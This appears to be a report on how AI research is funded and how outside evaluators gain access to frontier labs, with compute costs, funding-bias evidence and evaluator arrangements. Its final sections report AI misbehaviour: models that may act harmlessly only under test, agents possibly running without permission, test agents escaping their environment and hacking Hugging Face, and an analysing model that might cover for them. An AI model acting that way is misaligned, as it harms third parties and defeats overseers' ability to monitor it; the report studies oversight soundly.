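| EuroHPC (Europe) | 5,000 to over 50,000 GPU-hours | Days for small business awards, months for the largest scientific ones | EuroHPC staff or expert reviewers | Participating country, civilian work |
| Chipmaker's gift | Up to tens of millions of dollars a year | Months to install new machines | The chipmaker, sometimes with a government | An agreed subject, the chipmaker's own hardware |
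| AI company's credits | Often about $1,000 | One to three months | The company | Expiry date, the company's rules of use |

Renting gives researchers the most freedom, because a cloud company doesn't ask what the experiment is for. But a group that needs hundreds of chips at once may not find them at any price it can pay. SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm that helps AI companies find capacity, wrote in *The Great GPU Shortage* that renting a cluster is "like trying to buy drugs".

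University clusters are usually free or cheap for staff, who share them with other users. Princeton, for example, bought 300 H100s for its AI researchers. Together, they could train the 7-billion-parameter model in about eight days. A group using 30 of them would need about 81 days, longer than many job queues allow.

National programs are meant to fill the gap between a university's computing power and a company's. The United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers submit a short proposal, and the successful ones get time on a federal supercomputer or credits from a company. Companies donated much of what the pilot hands out. Nvidia promised computing and software worth $30m, Microsoft promised $20m in cloud credits, and OpenAI offered up to $1m in model use for research on safety and social effects. So a professor who applies to the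 government may still rely on a technology company. An official task force had recommended spending $2.6bn over six years on a full version, but Congress had provided nothing close to that by the end of the pilot's planned two years.

Britain's AI Research Resource relies mainly on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol funded by UK Research and Innovation, according to NVIDIA's *The AI Makers*. It has 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. A team using all of them could train the 7-billion-parameter model in 11 hours, but would need almost a year and a half for a run of 10²⁶ operations. No team gets the whole machine for nearly that long. The entry route provides 10,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of what the 7-billion-parameter model needs. Teams that want more have to win a competition, sometimes on a theme the government has chosen.

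EuroHPC, which the European Union and its partner countries run together, has more machines. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In 2025 EuroHPC opened quick routes for startups and other businesses, which fits the EU's aim of building up its own AI industry. EuroHPC promises these applicants decisions within days for up to 50,000 GPU-hours. Academics apply through separate, slower calls, and the largest scientific awards can take several months.

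Credits from AI companies are much smaller and mostly pay for querying the company's own models. In 2025 OpenAI's program for researchers granted up to $1,000, and staff reviewed applications every three months. Anthropic reviewed requests monthly and concentrated on safety research. A $1,000 credit is plenty for the survey of 10,000 questions, but at $50 per million tokens it pays for only 20 of the long agent tasks. Evaluators such as METR get larger amounts of free use. Researchers who use credits must also follow the company's usage rules, which may forbid the harmful requests that a safety researcher wants to test.

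### Nvidia's pledge to British researchers

In October 2026 Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers computing power valued at $250m, or $50m a year for five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reported that British cloud companies will provide it and that the work will focus on AI agents. The recipients include the Oxford-led BOLD lab, the SOFAIR project led by University College London, and Imperial College London. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not yet explained how it would divide the computing power among them.

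The amount of computing depends on the price Nvidia uses to value it. At $2.74 an hour, $50m rents about 2,100 H100s for a year. At $10.85, it rents about 530 B300s, which would do roughly 30% less work than the H100s if they ran at the speed Ai2 achieved. At either price, the whole five-year pledge would pay for only about one training run of 10²⁶ operations. That is still a lot of computing for studies of how agents misbehave, which rarely require training a large model from scratch. Each year's share would cover tens of thousands of experiments like the $800 one in the table.

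The pledge is worth more each year than everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away in 2025, but EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that it consists of capacity, not grant payments. The universities can't use it to pay salaries, so they will have to find money for engineers elsewhere, and a lab that can't hire them may leave some of its chips idle.

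Nvidia gains when more organizations can use its chips, an argument that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Ai2's models, made about open models on the podcast *Interconnects*. If a few giant customers dominate AI, they can design their own chips and buy fewer from Nvidia. Nvidia therefore has less reason than a frontier lab to mind research that criticizes frontier labs, though it would have more reason to mind research that favors limits on chip sales.

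### Ai2 and the OLMo models

For most of its history, Ai2 rarely had to worry about paying for computing, because Paul Allen's company Vulcan funded it from 2014 and his estate took over after his death in 2018. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology (FFST), a $3.1bn foundation set up on Allen's instructions and launched publicly in August 2025.

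With that support, Ai2 built OLMo, a family of language models first released in early 2024. Unlike most developers of open models, Ai2 publishes the training data as well as the weights. It also publishes the code, its tests and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Outsiders can repeat the training, change one step or look up what data a model was trained on.

Lambert worked at Ai2 on post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. For Tülu 3, Ai2 took the base model of Meta's Llama 3 and tried to improve on Meta's post-training. That let the team compete with a large company without paying for the most expensive stage of training. After leaving in 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that OLMo had been influential despite being "far from the frontier in performance". Lambert saw Ai2's best work as research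 infrastructure, because graduate students elsewhere could use it to study questions that Ai2 would never have had time for.

In August 2025, Ai2 won its largest known outside award, $152m over five years for open models that scientists can use. NSF is contributing $75m and Nvidia $77m, partly for research teams at four universities. Nvidia lists B300 systems and software as part of its share, so at least some of it is in kind. The new cluster, outside Austin, Texas, started running in May 2026.

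By then Ai2 had lost its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, whose departure became public on 12 March after about six months of talks with the board's chair, Bill Hilf. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models. Hilf told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether keeping pace with technology companies was the best use of charitable money.

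The arithmetic supports Hilf. Even if Ai2 had spent all $152m on H100 time at $2.74 an hour, it would have bought about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a single run of 10²⁶, with nothing left for staff, failed experiments or the other four years. But Lambert's account suggests that Ai2 didn't have to keep pace to be useful. A model that ranks well below the leading ones can still be the most useful to study if it is the only one whose training data researchers can read.

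Microsoft hired Farhadi later in March, along with Ai2's chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led OLMo and was a lead researcher on the NSF and Nvidia project. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 people on Microsoft's Superintelligence team, including the core of the OLMo group. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". It was a small share of the roughly 200 staff Ai2 had in March, but few people anywhere have trained a large model and published every step.

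FFST's plans may also have encouraged people to leave. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing Ai2's annual funding with a system of proposals, and that it would probably favor practical uses of AI over building open models. The annual funding had worked much like general support, while money for approved proposals is closer to a restricted grant. FFST replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that it was still developing its own strategies. Every Ai2 program planned for 2026 was already funded, but researchers could see that later support for their kind of work was uncertain, at a time when Microsoft was offering far more computing power. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these reasons influenced the departures.

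FFST's first chief executive, Lynda Stuart, stepped down less than a year after the launch, according to GeekWire's *Fund for Science and Technology*. In September 2026 the foundation backed a project of nearly $95m to design new biological molecules with AI, according to Axios' *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology* (2026). Almost half of the money went to the Allen Institute, a separate biology organization that Paul Allen also founded. This fits the reported preference for applications, though a single grant is weak evidence of a policy.

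Ai2's recent projects include more applied work. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertises a collaboration with the Allen Institute that uses open language models to study cells from people with Alzheimer's disease. In November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5m, plus $1.8m in cloud credits, to extend Google's weather model, NeuralGCM, so that it can project the climate 5 to 50 years ahead. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Ai2 will release the training code. The public gets an open climate tool, and Google also benefits because people it doesn't employ are improving its model.

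Ai2 is still developing open language models. Noah Smith still leads the $152m NSF and Nvidia project, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, has returned as research lead. But Olmicro's largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, and Ai2 designed the family for people with modest hardware. If FFST turned down every proposal for general-purpose models, the NSF and Nvidia project would probably support this work until about 2030. Ai2 would then need a new sponsor.

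### Which questions stay out of reach?

NSF justified its part of the award by arguing that the cost of AI models limits what academics can study. This most affects research on how training shapes a model. For example, to test whether removing descriptions of crime from the training text makes a model safer, a researcher would ideally train two models that differ only in that respect. At 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the pair costs about $320,000. A pair like the 70-billion-parameter model in the table costs $24m, more than any university group could normally spend on one comparison.

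Researchers can run the experiment on small models and hope that the result carries over to large ones, as it sometimes does. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the test scores of its four smaller Olmicro models and used it to predict the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. But the largest model was only about twice the size of the next one, and an average over many tests tends to change smoothly. There is less reason to expect results to carry over for a behavior like deceiving a supervisor, which a small model may not be capable of at all.

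Other questions require access to a model's internals, which researchers can't get with money alone. Customers of a closed model can send it text and read the reply, but they can't record the activity inside it, change its weights or see earlier versions from its training. With an open-weight model, researchers can record the activity and change the weights. Hugging Face's report for fall 2026 puts open-weight models two to five months behind the best closed ones in ability, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A server with eight H100s rents for about $22 an hour at October's price, so a doctoral student can afford to look inside many capable models or test how easily someone could remove their safeguards.

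Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists several outside studies that used more than a model's weights. Arb Research and its university partners searched Olmo 3's training data and examined its checkpoints, and showed that reworded copies of test questions can make a model look more capable than it is. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins checked whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which they should know nothing, match the information they rely on. Ai2 says that a fully open model was essential to every study it lists. That is clearly true of the Arb study, but much of another, on demographic bias in medical uses, could probably have been done with weights alone.

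Post-training is harder to study openly. Lambert wrote that fully open recipes for it are "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind. Companies now do much of their work at this stage and keep most of their methods private. Post-training shapes how a model treats instructions and whether it cuts corners to finish a task. An outside group can post-train an open model and watch these habits develop, but it can't tell how closely its recipe resembles a company's.

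Findings from one model also may not transfer to another. A researcher might publish a method for detecting lying from a model's internal activity that works on every available open model. To learn whether it works on Claude or GPT, the researcher would still need Anthropic or OpenAI to run the test or provide access to that activity.

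## Does the source of money change what is studied?

Some questions require more chips than almost anyone outside the labs can afford. Funders could still influence which of the remaining questions researchers ask, who gets paid to study them, what the researchers find, and which findings they publish. Medical researchers have measured most of these effects. In AI, there is plenty of evidence that different funders support different topics, but very little about why.

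### Four effects and the selection problem

| Effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| On questions | Researchers change topics after winning a grant, and similar researchers who narrowly missed one do not |
| On who gets funded | Grantees already differed from rejected applicants before any money arrived |
| On findings | Teams with different funders run the same test on the same system and get different results |
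| On publication | Finished studies appear in print or stay in a drawer depending on whether the funder would like the result |

Most studies of AI funding only compare the topics of papers with different backers. A difference in topics doesn't show that money changed anyone's questions, because funders also choose people who already agree with them.

Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year, half of them on the misuse of AI and half on bias. A funder worried about misuse gives grants to 40 of the misuse researchers and 10 of the bias researchers. Misuse then makes up 80% of funded papers and 20% of unfunded ones, although nobody has changed topic. If a grant lets each recipient write two papers a year, misuse also rises from 50% to 60% of all papers. The funder has then changed the field's output without controlling what any researcher studies, and students choosing a subject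 will notice which topic has more jobs.

Funders may also pick topics because others neglect them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) tried to predict what safety research AI companies would do, which helps governments and philanthropists work out what research would be left undone. A donor who used such a forecast would fund different topics from the companies without changing what any grantee wanted to study.

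### Drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how funding affects research because thousands of trials test whether a treatment works, and most reports name the sponsor. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

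Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion overall. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favorable conclusions, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would. (The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the record of a workshop, garbles the ratio for results as "about 30 times more likely".)

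The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of method, and more often properly kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often.

Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Its search, which ended in 2015, found only four papers that compared reports of side effects, too few to settle whether sponsorship affects such reports. The ratios also don't show why sponsored studies are more favorable. Companies may simply pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work.

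*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different sponsors. A drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved. Most of the gap came from selective publication. It shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller among preregistered trials. Differences in dosage, trial length and type of patient explained little of it. Oostrom also found that companies tend to test better drugs and choose weaker ones for comparison, so a simple count of favorable trials reflects those choices as well as bias.

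Documents that companies had to release in lawsuits show how results go unreported. At the National Academies workshop, Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, described 19 company trials of gabapentin for nerve pain. Seven were never published, and some of the published reports presented only selected outcomes.

Evidence about the choice of questions is less clear-cut. Bero told the workshop that Coca-Cola had been much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of projects with food industry sponsors concerned physical inactivity and 10% concerned highly processed food. A research center funded by tobacco companies supported peer-reviewed projects on carpet fumes but none that focused on secondhand smoke.

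These patterns suit the sponsors very well, but they don't show whether any scientist switched subject. Researchers have mostly studied that question through interviews and surveys. The University of Sydney (2018) reported that respondents with industry funding tended to describe a shift toward applied, commercial work. Respondents' opinions of industry's role depended a good deal on whether they had accepted its money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found no significant shift in academic agendas, and that people may not notice what influences their own choices.

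### What carries over to AI

Cochrane's ratios are a poor guide to AI research. A drug trial usually has a registered plan, a fixed outcome and a product that the sponsor wants to sell, and several teams often test the same drug. AI research has no general registry, and two teams seldom ask the same question in the same way. A foundation that pays for safety research has no product to sell, though it may have a strong view about how dangerous AI is. Much AI research resembles basic science, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* says that even within medicine, researchers know less about how funding affects basic science than about how it affects clinical trials.

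But selective publication can happen in any field, and good methods don't prevent it. An AI company that tests its model against a rival's is in much the same position as a drug manufacturer. Researchers could use Oostrom's method to compare the scores that different testers report for the same pair of models.

Research on social media is a closer match, because its authors often depend on the companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the authors behind 295 papers in leading journals had recently been funded by, collaborated with or worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. It found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed any.

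In three of the five topics Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified, about as many papers had company ties as one would expect by chance. Ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Companies might have steered academics away from studying their products and toward studying their users, or they might have supported people who were already studying users. The researchers write that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

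### Companies and universities compared

The early evidence on AI was mostly about how much research companies do. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company coauthor had risen from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and that companies' share of the largest models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT IDE, where Ahmed and Thompson worked, stresses companies' hold on computing power, data and skilled people. The *Science* article showed companies' growing dominance of AI research, but it couldn't show which topics academics would have picked otherwise.

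Coauthorship is also a loose measure of funding. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the funding acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers at ten AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when their data end. From 2018 to 2022, about half of all papers acknowledged public or nonprofit funding. These figures are minimums, since authors don't always mention a gift or free computing. Company-funded papers were about three times as likely as publicly or nonprofit-funded ones to become highly cited, so companies may have influenced the field more than their share of papers suggests.

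For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited conference papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19 and marked every sentence in the main sections that presented some quality of the research as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, while justice and autonomy came up in none. Only two papers mentioned possible harm. The share of papers with company authors rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods.

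The companies may not have brought these values with them. Of the later papers, 81% had ties to universities, and academics also have reasons to favor performance, which is easy to measure and pleases reviewers. The figure on harm is out of date, because in 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while academics did most of the work on ethics and bias.

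Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words related to risky everyday uses. Matching papers made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The table shows the counts, which split credit for joint papers, and the rates calculated from them.

| Topic | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 14.8 | 9 | 5.9 |
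| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 14.8 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 10.1 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 7.8 | 24 | 15.7 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addictive design | 16 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 4.2 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.3 |

Medicine and misinformation account for most of the gap. Without those two topics, companies and universities would each be at a little over 3%. Companies published on hallucinations and coding errors at twice the universities' rate, probably because those errors annoy paying customers. The universities may lead in medicine because three of the six have their own hospitals. A search for "hospital" or "financial" also catches many papers that aren't about risk. Strauss and colleagues classed only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the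 finance papers as safety research.

They attribute the gaps to commercial incentives and to an ideology centered on existential risk. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise traces companies' focus on alignment and testing to the profit motive. That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because it sorts papers by their authors' employers rather than by who funded the work. The Grey Hoodie study suggests that many of the academics also had company funding. Companies can also study bias without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues cite a report that Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons. If so, some of the apparent lack of interest reflects unpublished research.

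The selection problem applies to Strauss and colleagues too. They thank three foundations for funding, including Omidyar Network, a leader of the Humanity AI coalition. Omidyar may well have supported them because they were already suspicious of the companies. Their counts are still useful, since anyone can recalculate them.

In *Brainrot*, the closest follow-up so far, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025 for work on how AI might harm people's thinking or mental health. They found ten, two on addiction and none on the loss of skills. They also found little discussion of these harms in company documents on seven families of models. They did not repeat the comparison between companies and universities.

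Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons, one of which is that industry has captured academic research. They also point out that such harms are hard to measure and that other problems lead to quicker publications. They say their list rests heavily on their own perceptions. Psychologists may be doing some of this work in journals that the search didn't cover.

### Do philanthropists change the questions?

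Philanthropists often publish lists of what they want to fund, such as the 21 research directions in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that past calls mainly favored technical alignment work over research with human participants. Its examples, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and UK AISI's Alignment Project, come from a company and a government, so they are evidence about safety funding in general more than about philanthropy.

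The paper also argues that a funder offering everyone the same modest grant will get mostly computational studies, even if it has no preference for them. A computational study can cost under $1,000, presumably leaving out salaries, while a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A call for proposals shows what a funder wanted, but not what the applicants would have done without it. The Alignment Project could be a good test, because roughly 40 shortlisted teams did not get its first grants. If the funded teams moved into alignment while the unsuccessful teams returned to other subjects, the money changed what was studied. If they all carried on with alignment, the money mostly paid for work they already wanted to do. UK AISI would have to share the names of the unsuccessful teams for anyone to check.

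It is harder to judge how much donors contributed to the rise of capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous. Strauss and colleagues trace both evaluations and alignment research to philosophical writing about existential risk. They say these ideas spread through the companies and then into universities via centers such as CHAI at Berkeley and Stanford HAI. This is plausible for CHAI, but Stuart Russell had already raised money for the subject before Open Philanthropy's first grant, so the funder seems to have chosen someone who was already interested rather than persuaded him. They offer no evidence for HAI, since their note on the subject discusses Russell and Nick Bostrom but nobody at Stanford.

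Safety donors probably made evaluations arrive sooner and on a larger scale by paying for METR's work. But companies also need to know what a model can do before they sell it, and governments want to know whether it could help someone build a weapon. UK AISI tests for some of the same dangers as donor-funded groups, which is evidence that donors did not invent the demand. The evidence is weak, though, because government evaluators and charities recruit from the same small community.

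### The dispute over crowding out

Some critics accuse safety funders of crowding out research on harms that AI already causes. Timnit Gebru attacked these donors in a well-known 2022 essay, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good, and many of its members worry about human extinction. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the safety community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes it as describing close networks and shared jargon, with a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike.

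If the accusation is about money, it is true only if donors would otherwise have paid for work on present harms. There is little sign that the largest safety donors would have, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track has added a little money for that work.

If the source of funding has changed what researchers pay attention to, publications should show some sign of it. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that false information, discrimination and hate speech were still the leading safety topics at the main AI conferences in 2025, well ahead of malicious use. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) similarly found that peer-reviewed safety research covers a wide range of risks and isn't mainly about extinction.

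This makes a large shift of academic attention unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible, since work on bias could have grown less than it would have without safety money. A search of conference papers also misses the many pieces that safety researchers publish on forums. And it doesn't show whom ministers listen to, which matters a great deal to the critics.

Defenders of the safety funders reply that these topics were neglected before the money came. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described American researchers who studied AI's effects on society in their own time or on the few grants available. Some subjects were also embarrassing to raise at a university, and apparently still are. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one person said academics felt they couldn't discuss AI that automates AI research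 without risking their funding, and another mentioned the danger of being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The reply explains the early grants better than today's. The 2016 paper called for more money for ethics and policy as well as safety, so it is also evidence that work on present harms was short of funds. Safety has since attracted far richer donors. This doesn't prove that safety funding crowded out work on present harms, which might be just as short of money if safety donors had stayed away. But neglect is now a weak reason to give the next grant to alignment rather than to research on chatbot addiction, the subject of two conference papers in 2025.

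### Findings that funders didn't want

Researchers do sometimes publish findings that their backers would not welcome. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial face analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. One of the products came from Microsoft, where Gebru then worked. Strauss and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success, and on models that flatter their users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are another example, since two of them belong to a center that has received money and cloud credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies whose ties they counted.

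Medical trials show that such cases prove little, because research can favor its funders overall even when some results do not. According to Oostrom, Wyeth was the only funder of fourteen trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, and a defender of company funding could have cited the other two. But only one of the three trials with other funding favored Effexor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor.

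A finding that is unwelcome to a study's funder shows that the funder doesn't control everything, but it doesn't rule out bias. That would require comparing how often such findings appear in the funder's studies and in similar studies with other backers. Nobody can make this comparison for AI research yet, because there is no record of the studies that researchers dropped or never proposed.

Counterexamples also deserve more weight when publishing them is riskier. Anthropic risks little by reporting that its model flatters people, because it can retrain the model and earns credit for being frank. A company's grantee takes a bigger risk by publishing a result that could delay a product or lose the company a major customer. For a group that depends on safety donations, the equivalent would be a report that the danger its donors fear most is smaller than they think.

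## What can outside groups learn about a lab?

Anyone with an ordinary account can learn how a released model answers questions. An outside researcher needs the lab's cooperation to find out what an unreleased model can do or how the lab uses it. In 2026 a few evaluators got much deeper access than before, including desks in the labs' offices. The labs still decided much of what the evaluators could examine and publish.

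### Six kinds of access

| Access | What an outsider can learn | What the outsider can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the released model behaves with its filters on | What the model could do without the filters, and anything that happened before release |
| Special query access | What an unreleased or unfiltered model can do | Whether a poor result means the model can't do the task |
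| Visible reasoning | Whether a model failed, refused or held back | Whether the written reasoning is complete and honest |
| Model internals | What happens inside the model, and what it can do after more training | What the internal signals mean |
| Company documents | What the company tested, decided and worried about | Whether the documents are complete and match daily practice |
| Staff placed inside | How people and systems work from day to day | Anything the company keeps out of scope |

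Visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers. A model's internals include its weights and its activity as it runs.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that evaluators get into three levels. Each level combines access to the model with information about it, such as the company's own test results and details of its safeguards.

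At AL1, the lowest level, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its output, but they learn very little else. They may miss a dangerous ability because the model refuses a prompt or because they never find the right one. Charnock and colleagues call this a false negative. Evaluators can also overstate a danger, for example because they don't know enough about how the company will release the model.

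AL2 adds substantial information and a partial view of the model's internals. Evaluators might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which makes their measurements less noisy. They still can't retrain the model to bring out a hidden ability, so false negatives remain possible. AL3 gives them comprehensive information and full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. It probably produces the most accurate results, but evaluators can still misread what they find or fail to test for the right danger. Even an AL3 evaluator may not know how many copies of the model are running inside the company, or what the company lets those copies do.

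Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 long tasks. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tasks. At the price worked out earlier for Claude Fable 5, $50,000 per thousand tasks, that would cost $1.5m. Free tokens would remove this cost, but the evaluator would still have to run the tasks and read the results before the release date.

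Running more tests doesn't help if the model behaves better whenever it recognizes one. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a deceptive model that can recognize tests could look harmless during them and act differently afterward, and argued that evaluators therefore need to examine the model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says outside evaluators lack the time and access to test for this problem rigorously.

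### The Frontier Risk Report as a contract

METR published its first joint assessment of several labs in May 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asks whether AI agents working inside those companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have done this on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop. The process went as follows:

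1. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and read their unedited chains of thought.
2. Each company supplied nonpublic information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its research was progressing.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its nonpublic facts METR could publish.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to comments, but did not need their approval.

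Until a company approved any facts for publication, it could leave without METR telling anyone. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn, and readers might never have known it had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymize any nonpublic information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that it had not noted the removal of some interesting supporting details.

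METR stands by its conclusions, but it also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. This was one reason it offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

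Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is good editing, but an evaluator with nothing to lose might have included a few of these claims or worked harder to make them defensible. The missing comparisons between companies are a bigger loss, because a customer or legislator would probably want to know which company was most careful. By METR's account, its dependence on the companies affected what it left out, which is part of what capture means. There is much less evidence of a lasting shift, since METR disclosed the problem itself and called for stricter standards in later assessments.

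The terms were already better than some earlier ones, which required METR to get companies' approval for certain evaluation reports. One such arrangement lasted into the autumn of 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had little other confidential information to disclose.

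METR has also published criticism of a company it relies on. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey was too small and crude to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic continued to work with METR and by October had given it much deeper access.

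### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI let three outsiders into its offices to investigate how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, took part under a contract with METR. The three took no payment from OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in detail.

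The day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of questions that such an investigation should answer. The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six were close to questions on METR's list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behavior.

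The investigators could not examine three of METR's topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators could therefore report what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

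OpenAI also chose the dates and supplied the data. At first the investigators had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A company could use such a search to hide awkward cases. The investigators asked for more, and OpenAI invited them back twice, eventually providing another set of 1,196 transcripts that overlapped with the first. To check whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript behind each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The messages also came from OpenAI, but the check would have exposed a careless or crude selection.

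The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 of free credits, equal to about 5% of METR's total spending in 2024. But copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis or made the agents look better than they were. Using another company's model would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential data to a competitor.

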